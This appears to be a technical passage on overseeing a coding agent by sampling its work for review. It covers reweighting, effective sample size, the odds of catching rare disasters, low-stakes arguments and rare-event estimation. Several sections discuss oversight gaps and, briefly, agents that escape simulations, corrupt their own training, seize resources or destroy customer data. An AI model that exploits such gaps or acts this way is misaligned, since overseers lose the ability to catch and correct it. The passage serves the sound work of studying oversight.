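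A standard warning sign is a low effective sample size. For evaluations with weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the ratings have variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights are unrelated to them, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. With 1,000 equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,000. If 999 of the weights are 100 and one is 10,000, $n_{\text{eff}}$ drops to 110, so the single large weight makes the average only as precise as one from 110 equally weighted reviews. For weights scaled to average 1, the course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* give the equivalent form $n/(1+\operatorname{Var}(w))$ for $n_{\text{eff}}$.

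The formula depends only on the weights, so it can understate a sample's precision. The best allocation in the earlier table has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 868, yet it gives a more precise estimate than 1,000 uniform reviews because the larger weights fall on tasks with small residuals. Papers on active selection use "effective sample size" differently, to mean the number of uniformly sampled evaluations that would give the same variance. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) count evaluations combined with predictions, which gives about 1,530 for the same sample. Ma and Candès count evaluations used without predictions, which gives nearly 6,000.

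### Floors, mixing and clipping

The company can limit the damage in three ways. It can set a floor, a minimum value for every $p_i$. It can mix its preferred probabilities with uniform sampling, using

$$p_i^{\text{mix}}=(1-\tau)\,p_i+\tau\,\frac{n}{N},$$

where $\tau$ is the uniform share and $n$ the planned number of reviews. Or it can leave the sampling alone and clip the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. The table shows what each would do for the 20,000 tasks on which the grader was overconfident.

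| | Largest weight | Reviews of these tasks | Standard error from the 200 mistakes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 points | none |
| Floor of 0.2% | 500 | 40 | 0.3 points | none |
| Half uniform ($\tau=0.5$) | 198 | 101 | 0.2 points | none |
| Weights clipped at 500 | 500 | 2 | 0.07 points | +0.19 points |

A floor or a mixture takes some reviews away from more doubtful tasks, but the loss of precision is small. In the example with routine and doubtful tasks, making half the sampling uniform raises the standard error only from 0.0039 to 0.0040. An even mixture also keeps every probability at least half the uniform one, so the part of the variance that depends on the probabilities is at most double its value under uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès use an even mixture as their default when they collect labels one at a time.

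Clipping requires no extra reviews, and in this case it gives the smallest total error. But its bias makes the agent look better than it is on tasks where the grader is overconfident, and collecting more data at the same probabilities doesn't remove that bias. With the limit at 500, the estimate makes only 5% of the correction needed for these tasks. The engineers can't tell from the sample how much is missing, because they review only about two of them. Clipping is therefore best reserved for data already collected with badly chosen probabilities. A company still designing its scheme should use a floor or a mixture.

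Li and colleagues choose the uniform share from the data. They label a first batch of examples, use it to estimate how the predictor's errors vary, and pick the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for those error estimates to be wrong by up to a set amount. When the estimates are poor, the method moves towards uniform sampling. In large samples the best mixture is at least as good as either extreme, since both are among the options. The result is sensitive to how much error the user allows for.

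They recommend a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding shares of them. It did best in their tests on survey data, but it protects less against extreme weights. An equal geometric mixture of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000, whereas an equal additive mixture is about 1 in 200. A company worried mainly about an overconfident grader may prefer to add a floor.

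### Weights for an older version of the agent

Developers also use weights for a different purpose. Suppose they have reviews of January's agent and want to know how February's would have done, or want to train it on those reviews. They can give more weight to episodes that the new agent is more likely to produce. For an episode of $H$ actions, where $x_t$ is what the agent has seen before action $a_t$, the weight is

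$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

The probabilities of how the surroundings respond cancel, because they are the same for both versions.

A sampling weight is a single number per episode that the overseer chose and knows exactly, and a floor on the sampling probability limits its size regardless of episode length. The weight that corrects for data from an older policy is a product with one factor per action. If the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability at each step and the new one picks the first 60% of the time, each factor is 1.2 or 0.8. The factor averages 1 under the old policy, but its square averages 1.04. Over $H$ independent steps, the average squared weight is therefore $1.04^H$, and the effective sample size is roughly $n/1.04^H$.

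| Actions per episode | Average squared weight | Effective sample size from 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 962 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 676 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,551 | less than 1 |

After 200 actions, a typical weight is about 0.02, but the average is still 1, so a few episodes must have enormous weights. With 1,000 episodes, the few largest weights usually determine the result. The exact formula never gives a value below 1, so the last entry only means that the estimate is worthless. When episodes are long, old reviews quickly become less useful even if the two agents differ only modestly, as they do in this example.

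If the company also sampled January's episodes unevenly, it needs to multiply each episode's two weights. Many training algorithms limit the ratio for each action separately, which keeps the update stable but adds some bias. To measure the new agent, the company usually does better to buy new reviews of it.

### How much active selection has saved

Zrnic and Candès named their method active inference after active learning, in which a model chooses its own training examples. They tested it on fully labeled data and compared it with two kinds of uniform sampling, one that used a model's predictions and one that used only the labels.

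| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against uniform sampling without predictions | Labels saved against uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's | over 70% | about 25% |
| How income varies with age in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

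In the approval surveys, most of the reduction in labels comes from the predictions. If active selection needs 15 labels where plain sampling needs 100, and 25% fewer than uniform sampling with predictions, then the predictions alone cut the number to about 20. The income study gained more from selection, probably because errors in predicted income vary far more than errors in a yes-or-no answer, and because some people affect the estimated slope much more than others. A company with pass-or-fail reviews would probably see a reduction from selection closer to 25%.

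The result also depends on having a decent predictor. When Zrnic and Candès trained their model on only ten survey responses, active selection could do worse than uniform sampling. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, active selection needed 30–35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. The model was often overconfident, which led to tiny sampling probabilities and wide confidence intervals. Their tuned mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or unmodified active selection, and sometimes much better than both.

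The study by Angelopoulos and colleagues is closest to the company's problem, because it evaluates AI models and counts the cost of both the cheap and the expensive rater. They estimated how often GPT-4 gave a better answer than Claude 2.1 to people's questions on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rating came from a small Gemma model. Active selection reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have needed.

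Again, little of this came from choosing the examples. On the full set of questions, and on another task with human labels, active selection was only slightly better than the best fixed sampling rate. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers kept only the questions in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty. An ideal version that knew the cheap rater's true errors often did much better than the practical one, so the main obstacle is finding out where the rater is wrong. Pass-or-fail ratings reduce the potential gain further, because the errors of a rater that is nearly always right vary little.

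Ma and Candès try to make better use of imperfect uncertainty scores by learning a smooth curve that converts each score into a sampling probability, instead of assuming that the two are proportional. In their study of chest X-rays, labels chosen this way were as useful as nearly three times as many random labels used without predictions. The method also beat both proportional selection and uniform sampling with predictions. The study used labels for 10–20% of the X-rays, a much larger share than the company's 1%.

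These studies all measure a fixed set of data. Choosing examples to improve a grader is a separate problem, for which Ye and Benton found no gain over random choice. The company could sensibly start by reviewing uniformly sampled episodes for a month, which will show whether the grader's errors are concentrated in a recognisable group of tasks. If they are, it can oversample that group while keeping about half of the sampling uniform.

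## Detecting rare and serious failures

A company that reviews a random 1,000 of its agent's 100,000 tasks can estimate roughly how often the agent does acceptable work. The sample is much less useful for detecting rare, serious failures, such as deleting a customer's database. If ten of the tasks ended that way, there is about a 90% chance that the sample would contain none of them.

### The chance of reviewing at least one failure

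Suppose $k$ of the episodes are bad. The company misses any one of them with probability $1-p$. Because it flips a separate coin for each episode, it misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of reviewing at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each episode is sampled independently with probability $p$, the chance of sampling at least one of $k$ bad episodes is $1-(1-p)^k$. For this chance to reach 95%, $k$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$. When $p$ is 1%, that is 299 bad episodes. For small $p$, the required number is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$ and $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$.

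| Bad episodes | Chance that a 1% sample contains one | Sampling probability needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |

The precision of the average depends almost entirely on the number of evaluations, but the chance of catching at least one of a fixed number of failures depends on the fraction evaluated. If failures instead occur at a fixed rate $q$, their number is $k=qN$, and the chance of missing them all is about $e^{-qn}$, which again depends on the number of evaluations. If a company doubles its deployment but still does 1,000 reviews, it is as likely as before to see a failure, but about twice as many failures go unreviewed.

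These figures hold only if the engineers recognise every failure they review. If they notice only half, 598 bad episodes must occur before the company has a 95% chance of finding one.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the engineers review 1,000 tasks and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

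$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 clean reviews, the bound is 0.3%, or about 300 failures in 100,000 tasks. There may well be far fewer, but the sample can't rule out 300 at the 95% level. The Wilson interval used earlier gives a slightly higher limit of 0.38%, partly because it allows for error on both sides.

To show that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 clean reviews, which would cost \$30 million. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had the same problem with a simulated humanoid that DeepMind had trained to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than were used to train the humanoid. A test of a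 few thousand episodes would almost certainly have shown no falls.

### One large loss can dominate the average

Rare failures also make estimates of the average loss unreliable when they cost far more than ordinary ones. Suppose one task in 10 has an unacceptable result that costs the company \$100 to redo, and one in 10,000 causes \$1 million of damage. The average loss per task is \$10 from ordinary failures and \$100 from disasters.

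Losses from ordinary failures have a variance of 0.09 × 100², or 900. Losses from disasters have a variance of about 0.0001 × 1,000,000², or 100 million. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the average loss is about \$316 per task, nearly three times the average itself. Without the disasters, it would be about \$1.

About 90% of samples contain no disaster. The company then estimates a loss of about \$10 per task, or \$1 million in total, with a reassuringly small calculated standard error. If the sample contains one disaster, the estimate jumps to about \$101 million. The true loss is \$11 million, and a sample of this size will almost never give an estimate close to that.

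### Training on failures nobody has seen

If a disaster happens once in 10,000 episodes and the overseer evaluates a random 1% of episodes, the overseer will evaluate a disaster only about once in every million episodes. Until that happens, the developers have no rating that would make the behaviour less likely. A reward model doesn't solve this unless it can recognise the disaster without having seen a rated example.

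Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this even though their agents received a reward on every training episode. They took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training and ran each for 160,000 episodes. Later versions were not consistently more reliable than earlier ones, so choosing the last one would have been a poor way to get a robust agent. They attribute this to how rarely the agent fell during training.

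The regret bounds for learning from few evaluations don't help much either. *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* points out that standard bounds often grow in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. In the earlier example with a million episodes and 10,000 evaluations, the regret was about 21,000 when no episode could lose more than 1. If an episode can lose \$1 million, the same formula gives \$21 billion. That guarantee is useless when disasters occur once in 10,000 episodes, because the expected damage is only \$100 million.

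### When the company can correct failures in time

Sparse evaluation can still be enough if the company can tolerate a failure happening many times before it finds and fixes it. If the company reviews each action with probability $p$, the agent makes a given kind of mistake $1/p$ times on average, up to and including the first one reviewed. At 1% this is 100 times, however common the mistake is.

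Suppose a new version of the agent starts leaving a security hole in one task in 1,000. At 100,000 tasks a month, it will leave about 100 holes in the month it takes, on average, for one to reach a reviewer. If the review takes a week, the agent leaves about 23 more. At \$500 to repair each hole, the total of 123 costs about \$60,000, which the company can probably absorb. At \$1 million each, they cost \$123 million. One example may also be too few to train the agent not to repeat the mistake.

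This is the practical meaning of Christiano's low-stakes assumption, that only average behaviour over long periods matters. To argue in *low stakes alignment* that continued training is then enough, he splits the total shortfall into losses from single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system does $y$ at step $t$ and a well-aligned system makes every later decision. Let $y_t$ be what the system actually does and $y_t^*$ what the well-aligned system would have done. Moving the takeover by the well-aligned system one step later at a time, and adding up the changes, gives the total shortfall:

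$$\sum_{t}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

Each term includes the decision's later consequences. If the terms are small and training keeps reducing them on average, the total stays manageable.

The argument depends on the delay before retraining takes effect, $k$ in Christiano's bound. With sparse evaluation, the developers also have to wait for a failure to enter the sample. In the example, this wait averages 100,000 tasks, over four times as long as the 23,000-task review delay. Halving the review time would therefore do little to limit the damage.

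It also depends on the overseer recognising failures. Christiano first assumes that developers can compute $U_t$ exactly, then concedes that they can't, because some effects of a decision only show up years later. If an engineer can't see the security hole, reviewing more tasks doesn't help. Christiano adds that a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things can deteriorate through thousands of small changes.

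Finally, the assumption rules out systems that quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. In episode 17 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, the researcher Daniel Ziegler argues that the stakes are often too high for the assumption to hold. He thinks a very intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. This objection is serious for such systems, but with today's coding agent, the company has some control over the stakes. It can keep backups the agent can't reach, limit what the agent can spend, and require approval before the agent changes a live system. With these measures, the company can still correct some otherwise irreversible failures after a later review.

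### When even one failure is too many

In *learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. Reviewing episodes after the fact can't prevent the first catastrophe, so the agent has to learn from invented cases.

He assumes an oracle that can examine any record of an episode, real or invented, and determine whether it is catastrophic. A record should count as catastrophic only if what the agent saw was plausible and its decision was terrible. The agent can't consult the oracle during real work. Before each real episode, the developers search all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add any catastrophe they find to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. If the agent is a competent learner, this process eventually produces an agent that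 avoids catastrophes. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially, so nobody can search them all.

A practical version is adversarial training, in which a second AI system controls the simulated environment and gets a reward of +1 when it leads the agent into a catastrophe. The hope is that if this adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano says this approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own.

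The existence of the oracle is also a strong assumption. Christiano expects that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. *Online Learning 2*, which studies a related setting, requires a training phase in which failures do no harm and a starting hypothesis, containing a "grain of truth", about where catastrophes lie. Both are hard to guarantee. For example, an agent can do real damage during training if it escapes its simulation.

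### Searching where failures are likely

Adversarial testing is useful even without a guarantee, because finding a few failures takes much less work when testers know where to look. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict, from an episode's starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier versions, which failed more often and in similar ways.

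To find a failure, they drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they scaled each starting condition's sampling probability in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk, then reweighted the results. This is the earlier rule of sampling in proportion to the root-mean-square size of the outcome. If an outcome is 1 with probability $f$ and 0 otherwise, its expected square is $f$, so its root-mean-square size is $\sqrt f$.

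| Episodes needed | Simulated driving | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Across five agents, the median savings in searching for a failure were 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. The savings in estimating the failure rate at 95% confidence were only 14 and 34 times, respectively. They are smaller because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in roughly the right proportion, while a search only has to find one weak spot.

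The predictor also helped choose between agents. After 500,000 random tests spread over the 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 versions had never fallen, so the testers couldn't rank them. The guided method picked a version at least three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

If the final agent fails in ways the earlier versions never did, the predictor has no relevant training data. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

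The company can use such a predictor to choose which finished tasks to review, even though it can't choose which tasks its customers send. Suppose there are 30 disasters among 100,000 tasks, and the predictor puts 15 of them on a list of the 2,000 riskiest. The company spends 500 reviews on a random quarter of that list and 500 on a random sample of all the tasks. Its chance of finding at least one disaster rises to nearly 99%, from 26% if all 1,000 reviews were random. If none of the disasters are on the list, the chance falls to 14%, because only the 500 reviews from the full set of tasks can find one.

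### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a million runs probably wouldn't produce one. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of these failures by studying or changing the model itself. These methods require an automatic test for failure and access to the model's internals.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) benchmarked methods for estimating how often a particular token, or piece of text, is a small language model's top prediction for a random input. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, as measured on about four billion random inputs. Each method could call the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

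One group of methods searched for inputs that caused the rare output and reweighted them by how likely they were to occur naturally. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to the rare output, which required no example. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching did best. But searching fails when no one can find an input that causes the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

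Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the search methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. The best earlier method based on internal activity avoided this but tended to overestimate. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and an overseer worried about catastrophe may reasonably prefer one that overestimates.

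Newer methods estimate risk over whole responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's parameters for the same purpose, and describes how the method can fail when the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. Either the few examples that appear get very large weights, or none appear and the estimate is far too low. This problem is worse in long agent episodes because the weights multiply over the actions.

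### Forecasting from near misses

A sample with no failures may still contain near misses, which a pass-or-fail rating doesn't record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these with the elicitation probability, the chance that a model shows a given behaviour when it answers the same query again. A query that got a safe answer may get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts.

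Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that only one query in $n$ has a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$, $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to follow a power law in $n$, so the score $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These are roughly $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, so $-\ln Q$ shrinks by a third from the first to the second. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about one in 60.

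Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, with different numbers of queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a pass-or-fail test that found no failures would not have produced such a forecast.

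Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to get from the model's output probabilities. For an agent, the company would have to run each task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each and having engineers review every result would cost \$10.1 million. The company could have a grader judge the results instead, but the forecast would then include the grader's errors.

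The tests covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, with queries in both drawn from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines how these forecasts go wrong. Random noise typically makes them too high, while a tail that doesn't follow a straight line can make them too high or too low. They are too low if the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

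Suppose one task in 20,000 asks the agent to move a live database, and the agent destroys the data in half of those tasks. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of containing no such task, in which case its worst scores all come from other kinds of work. Over 100,000 tasks, the agent would destroy two or three databases. The paper proposes training agents so that their worst scores are easier to extrapolate. That may improve forecasts for the kinds of task the company has tested, but it can't reveal a danger that appears only in other kinds.

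## Setting the sampling probability against the cost of oversight

The running example uses a 1% review rate mainly because it makes the arithmetic easy. The right rate depends on whether the episodes would run anyway, because customers have ordered the work, or run only to test or train the agent. In the second case, it may be cheaper to run fewer episodes and review a larger share of them.

### When the episodes will run anyway

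In deployment, the company can work backwards. It decides what it needs to learn from a month's reviews, calculates how many reviews that takes, and divides by the number of tasks it expects, so $p=n/N$. For 100,000 tasks a month, the earlier formulas give these figures:

| What the company wants | Reviews | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate with a standard error of one point | 900 | 0.9% |
| The same, with a grader whose correlation with the engineers is 0.9 | 172 | 0.17% |
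| A two-point gap between two versions to show up as two standard errors | 3,600 | 3.6% |
| A 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | 3% |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one of 30 bad tasks | 9,500 | 9.5% |
| A new kind of mistake to happen 50 times, on average, by the time a reviewer sees it | 2,000 | 2% |

If the company grows, it needs no more reviews than before to measure the acceptance rate or detect a failure that happens at a steady rate. But to catch one of 30 bad tasks, or to limit how many times a new mistake happens before anyone sees it, the company has to keep reviewing the same fraction of tasks, so the cost of reviewing grows with the business.

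The company should use the lowest review rate that meets every requirement it isn't willing to drop. Reviewing 9.5% of tasks would cost \$950,000 a month, while running the agent costs \$100,000, so it would make sense to try concentrating reviews on risky tasks first.

### When episodes run only to provide information

Let $a$ be the cost of running one episode, including the grader's guess, and $b$ the cost of an evaluation. Running $N$ episodes and evaluating a fraction $p$ of them costs $N(a+pb)$ on average. With the corrected estimator, whose predictor has a correlation $\rho$ with the overseer, the variance is

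$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{p}+\rho^2\right].$$

When we multiply the cost by the variance, $N$ cancels:

$$\text{cost}\times\text{variance}=\sigma^2\,(a+pb)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{p}+\rho^2\right].$$

For any required variance, the cost is this product divided by that variance, so the best $p$ is the one that makes the product smallest. Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on $p$. One is $(1-\rho^2)a/p$, which grows when the company pays for many episodes that nobody reviews. The other is $\rho^2bp$, which grows when engineers review things the predictor could already explain. The product of these two terms doesn't depend on $p$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

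$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac ab}.$$

If $p^*$ is more than 1, the company should evaluate every episode. With $\rho=0.9$, $a=\$1$ and $b=\$100$, the first factor is 0.484 and the second is 0.1, so $p^*$ is about 4.8%. The table shows the cost, at different sampling rates, of matching the precision of 1,000 reviews without a predictor.

| $p$ | Episodes run | Reviews | Total cost |
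|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,810 | 198 | \$39,600 |
| 2% | 10,310 | 206 | \$30,900 |
| 4.8% | 4,733 | 229 | \$27,700 |
| 10% | 2,710 | 271 | \$29,800 |
| 50% | 1,190 | 595 | \$60,700 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | \$101,000 |

Evaluating every action costs about 3.7 times as much as sampling at the best rate, $p^*$. The exact rate isn't critical, though, because sampling at half or twice $p^*$ raises the cost by only 7%.

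Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same rule for combining a cheap rater with an expensive one. Their version replaces $a$ with the price of a cheap rating and $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$ with the cheap rater's mean squared error. They point out that earlier methods for choosing which examples to label took the ratio of expensive to cheap ratings as given.

The predictor's quality limits the savings more than the price of an episode does. With a correlation of 0.7, the best sampling rate is 10% and the total cost is \$61,500. With 0.5, the rate rises to 17% and the cost to \$83,900, and with 0.3, they rise to 32% and \$96,800. Even if running the agent were free, the total cost with a correlation of 0.9 would be at least \$19,000.

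Without a useful predictor, the best rate is 100%, because an episode that nobody reviews costs a dollar and adds no information. The formula gives a rate of 100% when $\rho^2$ equals $a/(a+b)$, which is a correlation of about 0.1 at the example's prices. Even a fairly weak predictor therefore makes some sampling worthwhile.

The company has to estimate $\rho$ before it can use the rule. In one set of experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled the first 200 examples in full, set the rate from those, and later combined both parts of the data, giving more weight to the more precise part. The improvement was smaller than when they took the settings from comparisons between other models, but their fixed rate still consistently beat using expensive ratings alone. A rough estimate is good enough, because if the company thinks $\rho$ is 0.9 and it is really 0.8, it will need more data than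 it planned but will pay only about 2% more than at the best rate for 0.8.

The rule can also help in deployment if the grader is expensive. Deployment episodes are free, so $a$ is only the price of a grade. At 10 cents per grade, with the same correlation, the cheapest way to match 1,000 plain reviews is to grade about 13,200 tasks and have engineers review 202 of them, which costs \$21,600. Grading all 100,000 tasks would raise the total to \$29,200, though the company might still do it to look for failures.

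In his 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano suggested scoring training methods by $N+1000F$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number that receive feedback. Lower scores are better, and each evaluation counts as much as a thousand episodes. A method that needs 100,000 episodes and 1,000 evaluations scores 1.1 million, while one that needs only 20,000 episodes but evaluates them all scores about 20 million. The measure therefore strongly favours methods that save feedback, although every episode still adds to the score.

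The variance of the corrected gradient estimate has roughly the same form as that of the corrected average, so the square-root rule applies here too. At Christiano's prices and a correlation of 0.9, it gives a sampling rate of about 1.5%. The rule leaves out bias, so it doesn't cover developers who train directly on a reward model's predictions.

### When imprecision has a price

These calculations assume a fixed level of required precision. If the company uses its evaluations to choose between versions of its agent, it can also estimate the loss from imprecision, because a wrong choice means worse work for customers. It can then add this lost reward to the reviewing bill and minimise the total.

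Theorists call this problem a bandit with paid observations. Let $c$ be the price of an evaluation, measured in units of the most that one episode can lose. If an unacceptable result costs \$100 to redo and a review costs \$100, then $c=1$. With $m$ evaluations spread over $T$ episodes and $K$ policies, the regret is of order $T\sqrt{K/m}$, as in the case where an evaluation covers only the chosen policy. Ignoring constants, the total is

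$$T\sqrt{\frac Km}+cm.$$

More evaluations reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m^*=\left(\frac{T^2K}{4c^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{total}\approx1.9\,(cK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

At this point, the regret is twice the amount spent on evaluations. For a million episodes and four policies, the figures are:

| Price $c$ | Evaluations | Share of episodes | Regret | Spending | Total |
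|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 0.25% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

When evaluations become a thousand times as expensive, the company buys a hundredth as many, and its total cost rises only tenfold. This is still bad, because the agent now loses a fifth of the possible reward on every episode. A deployment with a thousand times as many episodes justifies only a hundred times as many evaluations, so the best evaluation rate falls by a factor of ten.

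If feedback were free, the regret would be about 2,000, because it would grow as $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. With free feedback, trying the worse of two almost equally good policies adds almost no regret. When feedback has a cost, the learner incurs that cost in full for each observation, however close the policies are, and close policies take the most observations to tell apart.

Seldin et al. (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, proved a worst-case bound of this order and showed that no method can improve on it except by logarithmic factors. In their setting, the learner can pay to see how any policy would have done, including those it didn't use. Tucker et al. (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, let the learner pay to see only the reward of the policy it used, which is closer to having an engineer review finished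 work. They proved that the total is still at least of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and that a simple method that doesn't adapt its observations to the results can match it.

A learner that does adapt can pay much less when one policy is clearly best. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give an algorithm that handles both cases without knowing in advance which it faces. It balances three sources of loss, which come from changing its choices too abruptly, from changing them too cautiously, and from making extra observations. In the worst case, its total cost is of the same order as in Seldin et al.'s bound. If the rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best policy leads by at least $\Delta$, the total is of order

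$$\frac{\max\{c,1\}\,K\ln K\,\ln T}{\Delta^2}.$$

For four policies, a million episodes, a lead of 10 percentage points and $c=1$, the bound for the easy case is about 7,700, compared with about 19,000 for the worst-case formula. However, the easy-case bound grows in direct proportion to $c$, because identifying the best policy takes a certain number of evaluations regardless of $c$. At $c=1{,}000$ it exceeds seven million, so the worst-case bound of about 180,000 is the more useful guarantee. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also shows that an adaptive learner may need to query in only about $\log T$ rounds, whereas an earlier method always used its entire fixed query budget.

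The best version of an agent may depend on the task. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies a learner that sees $d$ features of each task, such as its size and programming language, before choosing a policy. The worst-case total is then of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so going from one feature to 27 triples it. The paper gives two algorithms that also do well on easy problems. One has the better dependence on the number of episodes but can do badly when some kinds of task are very rare. The other avoids this but adds logarithmic factors. Both require the exact frequency of each kind of task, which a company would know only approximately.

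### Paying first and then stopping

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study when an agent should stop observing its rewards if each observation has a cost. If each policy's rewards follow a fixed distribution, the best strategy is to observe for a while and then never again. An agent that skips an observation learns nothing, so it faces the same choice in the next round with less time left to use what it would learn. Observing therefore can't become worthwhile after a round in which it wasn't. In *The Price of Knowledge* (2026), Schur, Lago and Fiez prove a similar result for costs that differ between actions. A learner loses nothing by requesting all its labels in a first phase and none afterwards.

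Deciding when to stop observing is harder. One more observation rarely changes which policy looks best, though ten more might well do so. An agent that considers only the next observation will therefore value it at close to zero and stop too early. To avoid this, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best policy to catch up with the best, and multiply that number by the cost of each observation. The agent keeps observing while the total is less than a set multiple of the reward it expects to lose by committing now.

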